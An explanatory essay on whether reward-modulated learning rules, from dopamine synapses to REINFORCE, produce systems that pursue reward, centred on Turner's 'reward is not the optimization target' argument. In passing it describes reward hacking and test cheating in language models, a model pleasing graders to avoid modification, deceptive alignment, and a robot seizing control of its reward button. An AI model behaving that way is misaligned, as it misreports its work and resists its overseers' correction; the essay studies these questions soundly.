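# Do reward-modulated local learning rules make a trained system a reward seeker?

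## Being shaped by reward and pursuing reward

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, some of its actions bring reward, and whatever produced those actions grows stronger. Animals learn partly this way, and so do many artificial networks, including the language models behind chatbots. In brains and some artificial networks, this learning appears to use reward-modulated local rules. Under such a rule, each connection between neurons changes according to its own recent activity and a reward signal that reaches many connections at once.

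Reward shapes the behaviour of any system trained with reward-modulated local learning rules. This doesn't establish that the system pursues reward, meaning that it chooses its actions in order to get it, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether such systems do.

An experimenter puts a hungry rat in a box where pressing a lever releases a food pellet, and after some days the rat presses steadily. A review of the animal research, *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, distinguishes goal-directed actions, which animals perform with a representation of the goal in memory, from habits, which they perform more automatically and without one. Long practice can turn an action into a habit. So the rat may press because it expects food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. A third possibility, which matters a great deal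 to people who train AI systems, is that the rat presses for the burst of the brain chemical dopamine that food triggers, and would be just as happy to get that burst without food.

Watching the rat press the lever will not show which of these is right, but changing the value of the food helps. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, experimenters let mice fill up for 45 minutes on the flavour of liquid food they had been earning, then counted their lever presses while pressing earned nothing. Mice with limited training pressed less than they did after filling up on another flavour, so the food's current value was still part of what drove them. Habitual pressing would not have dropped. But the test does not separate wanting food from wanting the dopamine, because devaluing a food also reduces the dopamine response to it, as Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) point out in *A brief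 history of dopamine prediction errors*.

### The parts of a reward-trained system

A reward event is an event that counts as success, such as a rat getting a food pellet or a computer program passing its tests. The reward signal then changes the learner. In the rat it is a pulse of dopamine, and for the program it is a number. The two normally occur together, but an experimenter can separate them. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes mice that received the signal without a reward event. After an odour, Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard used light to stimulate the fibres of dopamine neurons instead of giving the mice water. Neurons in the striatum, a deep brain region central to reward learning, came to respond more strongly to the odour, as they typically do in mice trained with real rewards.

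A reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. In *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, Diederen and Fletcher (2020) give the example of someone who expects £10 and receives £16, an error of £6. If the person's learning rate is 0.5, the next prediction rises by half the error, to £13. Learning stops once the error reaches zero, even though the person may still find the money pleasant.

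A value function is a learned estimate of the future reward that a situation or plan will bring, usually with later rewards counting for less. If a food pellet is worth 1 and each second of waiting multiplies its value by 0.9, a tone that sounds two seconds before the pellet has a value of 0.81. A policy is the mapping from situations to actions that training produces. For example, an animal's policy might be to press a lever when it is in view and groom when it is withdrawn. Some learners use a value function to choose actions, while others adjust the policy directly.

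Credit assignment determines which parts of the system change after a reward. Before the pellet dropped, the rat may have sniffed a corner, turned round and then pressed. Ideally the reward mostly strengthens the connections that produced the press, but it can also strengthen those that produced the sniffing, so a rat can end up sniffing corners before it presses. Local rules rely largely on eligibility traces to assign credit. These are fading records of recent activity at each connection.

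The last pair of terms, model-free and model-based, describes how a system uses what it has learned. Suppose the pellets make the rat ill in some other cage, and the experimenter then returns it to the lever. A model-free learner acts on stored responses or values, so it keeps pressing until new experience at the lever lowers the stored value. A model-based learner plans with a learned model of the world, so it can work out that the lever brings pellets, which now cause sickness, and stop at once. The pair corresponds roughly to habit and goal-directed action, and people seem to do both. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) give the example of a beginner driver who plans each manoeuvre and a practised driver who changes gear without thinking.

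### Dopamine as a prediction error

Neuroscientists mostly interpret dopamine as the brain's reward prediction error. This interpretation dates from 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague matched recordings from macaques to the error term in temporal-difference learning, a machine-learning algorithm that compares value estimates at neighbouring moments. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons in those recordings behaved like the error term. They fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, did not change their firing when a fully expected reward came, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. With training, the burst moved from the reward to the cue. Later experiments tested whether dopamine activity causes learning. A rat that already expects food after one cue ordinarily learns little about a second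 cue presented alongside it, because the food is no surprise. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which stimulating dopamine neurons as the food arrived made rats learn about the second cue. Briefly silencing the neurons weakened what rats had already learned about cues.

Not everyone accepts this reading. Many dopamine neurons, particularly those that project outside the ventral striatum, do not show the pattern. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no reward attached. In the three rat experiments in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, experimenters triggered dopamine neurons while rats learned which events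 follow which. The rats linked the cues with whatever came next, but the cues did not acquire value of their own.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained some mice with about a minute between trials and others with ten minutes. The mice with ten-minute gaps learned in about 9 trials and the others in about 94, so both groups needed about the same total time. This result also challenges standard prediction-error models, which treat the learning rate as a free parameter and do not predict that it depends on the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues propose instead that a reward triggers learning about which cues came before it.

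The newest circuit evidence favours the standard view. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, the preprint behind Mesa's report, Uchida's team found that input from one type of striatal neuron causes a burst of activity in dopamine neurons, followed by a delayed dip. This pattern approximates the subtraction that temporal-difference learning requires, and it appeared even in mice that had not been conditioned. Vijay Namboodiri, a co-author of the timing study, told Mesa that the result does not "totally rule out" the rival model.

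The dispute affects what it would mean for an animal to pursue its reward signal. If dopamine also carries errors about neutral events, the signal that trains the animal is only partly about reward. On the standard reading, too, pursuing the signal would differ from pursuing food. A pellet that the rat fully expects produces almost no prediction error. An animal that sought dopamine pulses for their own sake should therefore, other things equal, prefer surprising food to reliable food, whereas an animal that simply wants pellets would have no reason to.

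### Four things a trained system might pursue

The rat's three readings need a fourth once a person, or a program acting for a person, hands out the reward.

A system might pursue the reward signal itself. Wireheading is acting on that signal directly instead of bringing about the reward event. In software, "the signal" can be ambiguous. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) distinguishes the reward number stored in log files from the reward that the training algorithm uses. A system that pursued the logged number could raise it without changing the reward used in training, and training would then not reinforce what it had done.

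*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes more finely between motives. A system might want the reward for the current episode, meaning the whole set of actions that share a reward. Or it might want only the return on its present action, which is the discounted sum of rewards from that point on. In basic versions of reinforcement learning, this return determines how strongly training reinforces the action. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models, the two motives produce the same behaviour. A third kind of system wants influence over how the deployed AI behaves and will give up reward to get it. This motive is not strictly pursuit of reward, though the same training could produce it.

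A system might instead pursue approval from the source of the reward signal. For a language model, that source is the grader, which is the program, model or person that scores its output. Such a model writes code that the grader will accept, whether or not it works, and may not pursue the number that reaches the training algorithm. In *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, makes a related distinction between an AI that wants reward itself and one that wants to force people to give it reward.

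A trained system might instead pursue the outcomes that trigger the reward signal, such as food or a finished task. Most designers hope for this, but the system may settle on an outcome that only accompanied the reward in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level.

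That agent may have wanted to reach the right-hand end. The remaining possibility is that it had no goal and was only carrying out a learned response, which was to run. Such a response can look cunning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post by the same team, describes a hypothetical model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped. This is specification gaming, which means earning reward through an unintended solution to the task, but the model could do it by following a narrow rule of thumb, without reasoning about reward.

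All four can produce the same behaviour during training. As long as every press brings a pellet and every pellet triggers the usual dopamine release, we can't tell from the rat's presses which of the four is producing them. A system may also combine them, acting from habit in familiar situations and pursuing an outcome in new ones.

### Definitions of a reward seeker

Broadly, a reward seeker is a system that chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded. The more exact definitions in use differ in which systems they include.

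Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, defines a "reward optimizer" by its choices. Such an agent collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For the rat, that means choosing the dopamine pulse with no pellet over the pellet with no pulse. Turner does not require the agent to represent reward explicitly or to search for ways of getting it.

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their causal test is to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes with it. In one of their examples, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Under their definition, the grader can be a monitor that watches the model long after training,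 and the model may pursue approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Reward-seeking is also relative to a setting, since a model might think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat.

Byrnes distinguishes between weak and strong wireheading drives. An agent with a weak drive wants a higher reward signal, other things equal, while one with a strong drive would do anything to get it. Byrnes very roughly equates the drive in people with the wish to feel good, and thinks that almost everyone has the weak form and almost no one has the strong form. Either form requires the agent to have some concept of reward, or of feeling good, that it can want.

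These definitions classify some ordinary cases differently. OpenAI once trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues exclude this agent because it had no awareness of a grader. It arguably meets Turner's test, at least within that game, because it pursued points at the expense of finishing the race. But it is unclear how reliable this preference was. If the designers had moved the points elsewhere, the agent would presumably have kept circling until further training changed its policy, which looks more like a learned response than a preference for reward.

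A person might enjoy the satisfaction of finishing a job, but would rather get the job done and feel no satisfaction than feel satisfied with the job undone. Such a person has Byrnes's weak drive but not the strong one, and fails Turner's test.

A model might satisfy its graders only so that its developers will not modify it. Højmark and colleagues would count it as a reward seeker, because their definition includes models that want approval as a means to something else. The model has neither of Byrnes's drives, because approval stops mattering to it once the threat of modification is gone. The result of Turner's test depends on whether the model believes that developers are watching when it chooses.

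The case closest to local learning rules is a rat with two levers, one for food and one that stimulates its dopamine neurons directly. Suppose it comes to press the second and ignore the first through repetition alone. This rat can be a reward seeker under Turner's definition even if it has no idea of reward and no expectation about what the lever does. The other two definitions require something in the rat to represent what it is getting.

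## How a reward-modulated synapse learns

When a rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet, its brain has to strengthen the connections that made it press. Dopamine alone doesn't single them out, because dopamine neurons branch widely and their pulse reaches many connections that had nothing to do with pressing. The pulse also comes late. A nerve impulse lasts a few milliseconds, but the pellet may drop a second or more after the press, when the rat is doing something else. This is called the distal reward problem, and Izhikevich (2007) tackled it with a simulated network in *Solving the distal reward problem through linkage of STDP and dopamine signaling*. Reward-modulated local rules offer a solution, and they are easiest to understand as a series of additions to an older idea.

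### From two factors to three

A synapse is the connection between two neurons, and its strength, or weight, determines how much an impulse in the sending neuron excites the receiving one. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse strengthens when the two neurons are active together. A Hebbian rule therefore has two factors, the activity of the sending neuron and the activity of the receiving one. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* that the synapse does not change if impulses arrive while the receiving neuron is at rest, or if the receiving neuron is excited without an impulse from the sending one.

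Experiments in the 1990s showed that many synapses strengthen if the sending neuron repeatedly fires a few milliseconds before the receiving neuron, and weaken if it fires a few milliseconds after. This is called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, where a spike is a single nerve impulse. *Three-Factor Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Mazurek, Caputa and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which the effect shrinks exponentially as the gap between the spikes grows. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds would produce 61% of the maximum effect, and a gap of 60 milliseconds would produce 5%.

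Neither version distinguishes success from failure. Sending and receiving neurons fire together when the rat sniffs or turns as well as when it presses, so a purely Hebbian rule would strengthen the synapses behind all three actions, whether or not a pellet arrives. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, class this as unsupervised learning. It picks up correlations between neurons but uses no information about whether a change was useful.

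A three-factor rule separates the record of joint activity from the change in weight. When the two neurons fire together, they leave an eligibility trace at the synapse, and in the simplest version the weight stays where it was. The trace then fades:

e(t) = e₀ · exp(−t/τ)

Here e₀ is the size of the trace just after the joint activity, t is the time since then, and τ is the time constant, the time the trace takes to fall to about 37% of its starting size. Gerstner and colleagues think of the trace as a temporary state of the molecules at the synapse. Standard recordings of the synapse's strength do not reveal it.

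The third factor, M, turns what remains of the trace into a lasting change:

Δw = η · M · e

Δw is the change in weight and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step. In the versions built for reward, M is the reward prediction error. Each synapse has its own trace, but M is the same everywhere the signal reaches. A synapse without a trace does not change, however large the reward. If the reward is smaller than expected, M is negative and any synapse with a positive trace gets weaker.

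M does not have to represent reward. Gerstner and colleagues also consider surprise and novelty, which would fit the evidence that some dopamine signals do not encode value.

### Timing and credit

Suppose a neuron that responds to the sight of the lever fires just before a neuron that starts a press. The trace at the synapse between them jumps to 1, then decays with a time constant of one second. The learning rate is 0.1. The pellet is worth 1 and the rat expected 0.2, so M is 0.8.

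If the pellet comes one second after the press, the trace has fallen to 0.37 and the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.029. If it comes after three seconds, the trace has fallen to 0.05 and the weight rises by only 0.004. If no pellet comes at the one-second mark, M is −0.2 and the weight falls by about 0.007.

If a neuron fires only when the rat is chewing, the synapse that excites it has no trace when the dopamine pulse arrives, and the pulse is over by the time the neuron fires. The synapse gets no credit on that trial, even though few neurons in the brain have activity so closely tied to food. If the next pellet is a minute away, the trace left by chewing will fade long before it arrives.

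A neuron that predicted the pellet does get credit. Suppose the dispenser clicks half a second before each pellet drops, and a neuron has come to fire at the click. The trace at the synapse that excites it is still at 0.61 when the reward arrives, so this synapse gains about 0.049, more than the synapse that produced the press, even though the neuron did nothing to cause the pellet. On a single trial, credit depends on how recently a synapse was active, whether or not its activity caused the reward.

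Repetition corrects some of these errors. Sniffing comes before some pellets, but it also comes before many moments when an expected pellet fails to appear, so the gains and losses at its synapses tend to cancel. Gerstner and colleagues point out that only synapses whose activity correlates with reward over many trials strengthen consistently. Repetition does not remove the credit for the click, because the click comes before every pellet.

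The trace's time constant has to match the timescale of the behaviour. Gerstner and colleagues imagine a baby who makes three grabs at a bottle of milk, each lasting about a second, and succeeds on the third. If the trace lasted much less than a second, it would be gone before the milk arrived. If it lasted much longer, the failed grabs would get nearly as much credit as the successful one. With a time constant of ten seconds, a grab made three seconds before the milk would keep 74% of its trace, and one made a second before would keep 90%. Theorists therefore expected traces of roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds for simple actions, though physiologists had hardly any measurements at the time.

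### The link to policy gradients

One can derive a very similar rule mathematically by asking how to change a network's weights so that the network gets more reward. Methods that do this by adjusting the policy directly are called policy gradients, because they move the weights up the slope, or gradient, of expected reward. Williams (1992) derived a family of these methods, called REINFORCE, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*.

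The derivation starts with a neuron that fires partly at random. Each of its inputs has an activity x and a weight w. The neuron sums the products xw to get a total s, and fires with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), so a larger total makes firing more likely. Its output y is 1 if it fires and 0 if it stays silent. The next step is to calculate how a small change in one weight would have changed the log probability of the output the neuron just produced.

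1. That logarithm is ln p if the neuron fired and ln(1 − p) if it did not. Its slope with respect to p is 1/p in the first case and −1/(1 − p) in the second. A single expression covers both: (y − p) / [p(1 − p)].
2. The probability p changes with the total s at the rate p(1 − p).
3. The total s changes with the weight w at the rate x.

Multiplying these together cancels p(1 − p) and leaves (y − p)x. Williams calls this quantity the characteristic eligibility of the weight. The learning rule multiplies it by the reward R, less a baseline b:

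Δw = η(R − b)(y − p)x

This has the same three factors. Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y − p is how far the receiving neuron's output departed from its average, and R − b is the broadcast signal. The baseline b may be any number that does not depend on what the neuron just did. A common choice is a running average of past rewards.

A small example shows why the rule raises reward on average. Let p be 0.3, x be 1 and η be 0.1, and suppose the neuron gets a reward of 1 only if it fires. The baseline is the average reward, 0.3. When the neuron fires, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. When it stays silent, both the reward and the firing are below average, so the weight rises by 0.1 × (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.009. The neuron fires 30% of the time, so the average step is 0.021. This equals η times the true slope of expected reward, which is p(1 − p) = 0.21. With a baseline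 of zero, the steps would be 0.07 and 0, with the same average.

Williams proves the general result for whole networks in which every unit receives the same reward number. If all the weights have the same learning rate, the average weight change is the learning rate times the gradient of expected reward. Williams also stresses that the network follows this gradient on average without computing it or storing the information needed to compute it. A network can thus become better at getting reward without estimating how much reward an action will bring.

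For delayed rewards, Williams adds up (y − p)x over every step of an episode and multiplies the sum by the single reward given at the end. The sum works as an eligibility trace that doesn't fade during the episode.

Real synapses may not compute y − p, and many models use STDP instead. Frémaux and Gerstner show that the baseline then matters much more. In Williams's rule, y − p averages to zero, so a badly chosen baseline has no effect on the average step. The STDP term may not average to zero, and when it doesn't, a baseline below the mean reward makes the weights drift in one direction whether or not the neuron's activity led to reward. The synapse then no longer learns properly from reward.

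A single running average of reward does not work for an animal that learns several tasks. Suppose one task typically yields a reward of 0.9 and another 0.1. The average over both would be about 0.5, so ordinary performance would count as a success in the first task and a failure in the second, and the animal would learn neither. Frémaux and Gerstner conclude that each task needs its own average. Some part of the animal must then track how much reward to expect in each task, but it need not be the part that selects actions. In models where one structure, the critic, represents values and another, the actor, chooses actions, only the critic has to estimate reward.

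### Measurements at real synapses

Gerstner and colleagues review experiments that looked for eligibility traces directly. In most of them, the experimenters activated both sides of a synapse, supplied a chemical signal after a delay, and measured whether the synapse had changed.

The best-known result comes from the striatum. In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines* (2014), Sho Yagishita and colleagues studied the small bumps on which a neuron receives much of its input. They used light to release glutamate, the chemical a sending neuron would normally supply, then made the receiving neuron fire three spikes, and repeated this pairing ten times over about a second. At various delays, they also used light to make dopamine fibres fire for about 0.3 seconds. After 15 rounds, they measured the volume of the spine, which indicates the strength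 of the synapse. Spines grew only if the dopamine came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate input. Dopamine had no effect when it came a second before the input or four seconds after the pairing ended.

*A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning* (Shindou et al., 2018) questions whether this result shows a trace at all. Shindou and colleagues read the data as showing that the glutamate and the dopamine had to overlap, and that a spine did not grow if dopamine came only after the input had stopped. Gerstner and colleagues, reading the same data, report growth when dopamine came one second after the pairing ended. The published window supports their reading, because Yagishita's team measured delays from the start of a one-second pairing and the window extends to two seconds.

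In slices of mouse striatum, Shindou and colleagues paired an input with three spikes in the receiving neuron, 60 times at ten-second intervals. Without dopamine, this weakened the synapses by about a third in neurons with D1 dopamine receptors. The team then used a flash of ultraviolet light to release dopamine at chosen moments. Synapses grew stronger when the dopamine came two seconds after they were active, but not when it came earlier or later. This is good evidence for a trace, but the trace doesn't have quite the shape that the equation gives it. If the trace only decayed, synapses active immediately before the reward should get the most credit. A trace that rises and then falls might be a better model, a possibility Izhikevich had already raised.

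Other brain areas use different chemicals and time windows. Gerstner and colleagues describe a study by He and colleagues of slices of visual and prefrontal cortex. When the sending neuron fired first, noradrenaline strengthened the synapse if it arrived within 5 seconds, but not after 10. When the receiving neuron fired first, serotonin weakened the synapse if it arrived within 2.5 seconds, but not after 5. The two orders of firing therefore seem to leave separate traces. Dopamine had no effect in visual cortex but helped strengthen synapses in frontal cortex.

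Results from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory for places, fit the theory less neatly. In *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, Brzosko and colleagues paired spikes in the order that normally weakens a synapse, about a hundred times over eight minutes. Adding dopamine within a minute or so turned the weakening into strengthening, but adding it ten minutes later did not. They interpret this as a solution to the distal reward problem. But Gerstner and colleagues suspect that a trace lasting for minutes may belong to the process that makes memories permanent, because it would be too slow to pick out the right action.

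In the other hippocampal experiment, Bittner and colleagues stimulated inputs to a neuron and then triggered a long electrical discharge in it, called a plateau potential. Only five pairings changed the synapses by around 200%, even when the input and the plateau were one or two seconds apart. Gerstner and colleagues count the plateau as a possible third factor, perhaps one that a broadcast signal sets off in some neurons. The plateau is not a broadcast signal, because it occurs in one neuron at a time. The synapses also strengthened when the plateau came before the input, so here, unlike in the striatum, activity that follows the signal can also get credit.

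Together, the experiments are strong evidence that synapses hold traces for about as long as the theory requires, and that a later chemical signal can act on them. They provide much less evidence about M. The experimenters decided when the signal would arrive, so they did not test whether it equals reward minus expected reward. The evidence for the subtraction comes from recordings of dopamine neurons, which are subject to the disputes described earlier. The experiments also do not rule out other ways of bridging the delay, such as neurons that keep firing until the reward arrives.

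### Izhikevich's simulation

Evidence that one synapse can hold a trace leaves open whether a signal sent to thousands of synapses can selectively change the ones that helped produce the reward. Izhikevich tested this on a simulated patch of cortex before any of these experiments. His patent of the same title (2012) describes the simulation in full. The network had 1,000 neurons and about 100,000 synapses. The neurons fired about once a second, mostly at random, and kept firing during the delay before a reward, when earlier models had generally needed them to be silent.

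In the first test, Izhikevich picked one synapse and set its strength to zero. Every few minutes, by chance, the synapse's receiving neuron fired within 10 milliseconds after its sending neuron. Each time this happened, a pulse of simulated dopamine was the reward, and it reached every synapse in the network after a random delay of one to three seconds. In 42 of 50 runs, the chosen synapse rose to its maximum strength within a simulated hour, after about 40 rewards.

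The solution depends on the narrow timing window of STDP. The trace has a time constant of one second, and it usually survives until the reward because random firing rarely overwrites it. Izhikevich estimates that two neurons that each fire once a second will fire within 50 milliseconds of each other only about once in 20 seconds. Many other pairs of neurons happen to fire together just before a pulse, and their synapses change too. But they fire in random order, and Izhikevich made the weakening side of the STDP rule 50% larger than the strengthening side, so those synapses tend to weaken over many rewards.

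Next, Izhikevich trained the network to respond to a stimulus. One group of 50 neurons represented the stimulus, and two other groups, A and B, represented two movements. The network received dopamine whenever A fired more spikes than B. Within 100 trials it was choosing A nearly 80% of the time. After 400 trials Izhikevich began to reward B instead, and the network switched in fewer than 50 trials. It learned the correct response in all 20 repetitions of the experiment. While A was being rewarded, the connections from the stimulus group to B also grew stronger, though less than those to A. Some B neurons had fired on trials that A won, so the dopamine strengthened their connections too.

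The last test is the most relevant to whether a network can come to anticipate reward. Izhikevich let 100 neurons inside the network control the dopamine, so that the network received more of it when they fired more. At the start, only a stimulus representing the reward event could drive them strongly. Izhikevich then presented a cue about a second before that stimulus. Within a few trials the dopamine-controlling neurons were firing at the cue, and their response to the reward event shrank. When a second cue came before the first, the response moved to the second. This shift arose, without being programmed, from applying the same learning rule to the synapses on the dopamine-controlling neurons. It resembles the shift in monkeys' dopamine neurons.

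The network did not reproduce a full prediction error. Its dopamine did not dip when the reward event failed to occur, and an unexpected reward event after training produced a weaker response than it does in animals. Frémaux and Gerstner also note that Izhikevich's rule does not subtract expected reward. They call it gated Hebbian learning, in which synapses generally weaken and sparse, positive rewards turn on strengthening. That suits a task in which one synapse should strengthen and the rest should weaken. The simulation is therefore good evidence that traces can solve the problem of delay, but it doesn't test the rule with M as reward minus expected reward. Izhikevich also says the method would fail in a brain that carried information in firing rates rather than in the precise timing of spikes.

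### What the rule leaves open

In all of these rules, reward multiplies the change in weights, but it need not be an input to the network. Whether a neuron in Williams's network fires depends on its inputs and weights, and the reward is not among them. If an engineer trained such a network and then switched off learning, it would keep behaving the same way with no reward signal. The argument that reward only builds dispositions starts from this fact.

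In an animal, information about the reward event also reaches the neurons that choose actions through the senses. A rat, for example, sees and tastes its pellets. Frémaux and Gerstner note that chemicals like dopamine also change how readily neurons fire, so dopamine may reach these neurons as more than a teaching signal. The learning rule neither requires these routes nor rules them out.

The rule also strengthens synapses from neurons whose activity predicts reward, as long as that activity comes before the reward. Two neurons might both excite the one that starts a lever press. One responds to the sight of the lever, and the other fires whenever the rat expects a reward from what it is about to do. If both are active a second before the pellet, their synapses have equal traces, and in the worked example each gains 0.029. The equation has no term for what a neuron's activity represents.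 If the first synapse comes to dominate, the rat has a reward-shaped disposition to press at the sight of a lever. If the second does, the rat presses because it expects a reward, which makes it a reward seeker in the broad sense.

The rule can credit a neuron that represents an expectation of reward only if the network already has such a neuron and it is active at the right moment. Frémaux and Gerstner observe that standard reinforcement learning theory assumes the animal has a useful representation of its situation and does not explain how the animal learns it. Whether a network contains an expectation of reward for the rule to strengthen therefore depends on how the network is built and what else it has learned.

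## The view that reward only shapes dispositions

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by strengthening the thinking that led to it. In Turner's view, that thinking is mostly about the world, and systems in training will mostly have no thoughts about reward for a learning rule to strengthen. A system trained with reward should therefore come to care about things like pizza, or getting trash into a can, much more than about reward.

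The argument contains three claims. First, the textbook definition of reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward signal describes the training, and does not imply that the trained system has the same aim. Second, a reward function is a schedule for strengthening some tendencies and weakening others. This is Turner's reading, whereas engineers often read a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is. The third claim is a prediction that systems trained by reinforcement will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. The first two claims could be true even if the prediction fails.

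Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, accepts the point about definitions but thinks that some forms of reward-seeking are very likely anyway. Turner thinks the point still needs making because prominent researchers miss it, and recalls challenging Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, for presenting trained systems as reward maximisers in a talk. A reader suggested that Bengio might only have meant that training searches for a policy with high reward. Turner replied that Bengio was describing how trained systems behave in situations unlike their training.

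### The pizza and the trash robot

In Turner's first example, you go for pizza with friends after work, and the first bite sets off the reward signal. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite. You thought that it would be fun to see your friends and that the pizza shop was nearby. You took out your wallet because you had just ordered, and you raised the slice to your mouth because you were hungry and it was in front of you. None of these thoughts is about reward, but they all become more likely in similar situations, so you end up with reward-shaped dispositions to see friends and eat pizza.

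In a variant of the case, you go to the same shop thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding". Credit assignment strengthens that thought along with the others that preceded the reward, so you will more often do things because you expect them to be rewarding. Turner accepts that enough evenings like this would lead towards wireheading, although each one would also strengthen ordinary thoughts, such as where the shop is. The two versions have the same pizza and the same reward signal, and differ only in what you were thinking beforehand.

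In the second example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. This strengthens rules such as "if there is trash near the centre of view, grab it". The robot later learns that the button triggers the reward signal and that it could press the button itself. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds pleasant, with "cognition-updater". The robot then knows that pressing the button would update it to press the button more often. Turner asks why it would want that, since training has strengthened its thoughts about trash, and learning a new fact about the button does not give it a new desire.

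Quintin Pope, who developed the argument with Turner, adds that the robot might still want to control the button to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values. The robot would then be seeking power, but it would have no reason to keep pressing the button.

### How far the learning rule supports this

The learning rules support part of the argument. Williams's rule does not itself insert a thought about reward into the system. It also allows two systems to receive identical rewards and end up with different motives, as in the two versions of the pizza evening.

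The claim that reward strengthens the computations that led to it is less secure. Turner edited the essay in November 2022 because the claim is not true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A policy gradient changes the weights in whatever way most easily makes a rewarded output more likely, which could strengthen a different computation from the one that produced the output. Local rules depart from the claim in another way, because they also credit activity that did not cause the reward, such as the response to the dispenser's click.

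Nor is it enough for a thought about reward to be present. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a thought about reward can be part of the output that training makes more or less likely. Suppose a model has such a thought on a fraction p of its attempts, and those attempts earn Δ more reward on average than the others. If a single weight controls how often the thought occurs, Williams's rule changes that weight by an average of

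η · p(1 − p) · Δ

per attempt, where η is the learning rate. If p is zero, nothing happens, which is Turner's point about the robot. If p is one in a thousand, the average change is about 250 times smaller than it would be if the thought came up half the time. And if Δ is zero, the gains and losses cancel. Like the rat's sniffing, thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be grows consistently only if it leads to more or better pizza. So the rule supports Turner's view that a thought must occur before reward can strengthen it. Whether reward then does strengthen it depends on whether the thought helps.

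One experiment suggests that a model learns from the reasoning behind the answers it is trained on, as well as from the answers themselves. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), Turner and colleagues gave a language model coding problems with a prompt that encouraged it to cheat on the tests. They discarded every answer that cheated, which left 146 honest ones, and trained models on these answers and the reasoning behind them, without the prompt. GPT-4o cheated more after this training than before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less, but every model cheated more than it did after training that kept the prompt. About half of the reasoning in the training set mentioned a test case, and about a third stated an intention to pass the tests.

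Turner calls this a win for the idea that reward reinforces previous computations. The experiment shows that a model can learn a bad habit from good answers, but the researchers trained the models to imitate text that contained the suspicious reasoning. One commenter points out that strengthening a written line of reasoning is different from strengthening the hidden computation that produced an output, and only the second would confirm Turner's older claim. Training on the answers alone would help separate the two, and the researchers agreed that this would be a valuable test.

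### Why an agent might refuse the button

Turner also argues that a system that can plan has a reason to avoid rewards that would change its goals. Suppose the trash robot cares about trash and understands how its training works. It can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button and so stop collecting trash, so it leaves the button alone. The same reasoning works for almost any goal other than reward. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, does not want to become a person who cares only about a drug.

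The argument depends on when the robot first presses the button. A young robot that hits it by accident while exploring will get reward and become more likely to hit it again. Turner therefore advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

None of this follows from the learning rule. The robot needs a stable goal, a correct prediction of how training will change it, and the ability to act on that prediction, and a policy of learned responses may have none of these. Foresight could also give the robot a reason to score well, so that training leaves its goal alone. AI safety researchers call this deceptive alignment. *Physics of RL* (2026), a mathematical study of when reward-seeking emerges, treats reward-seeking as a necessary condition for deceptive alignment.

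### Which systems the argument covers

In a note added in September 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as Williams's REINFORCE and the later PPO. Turner also thinks that intelligent systems will probably acquire some desire for reward, but that it will be weaker than their other goals and will form after them.

The desire may be fairly strong in people. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner guesses that most people who weren't very hungry would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This is very close to the choice Turner uses to define a reward optimizer, but it isn't a counterexample, for two reasons. A reward optimizer has to choose this way reliably, and most people would presumably not give up their friends for the feeling of having friends. Turner also doubts that pleasure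 and reward prediction error are the same thing in the brain.

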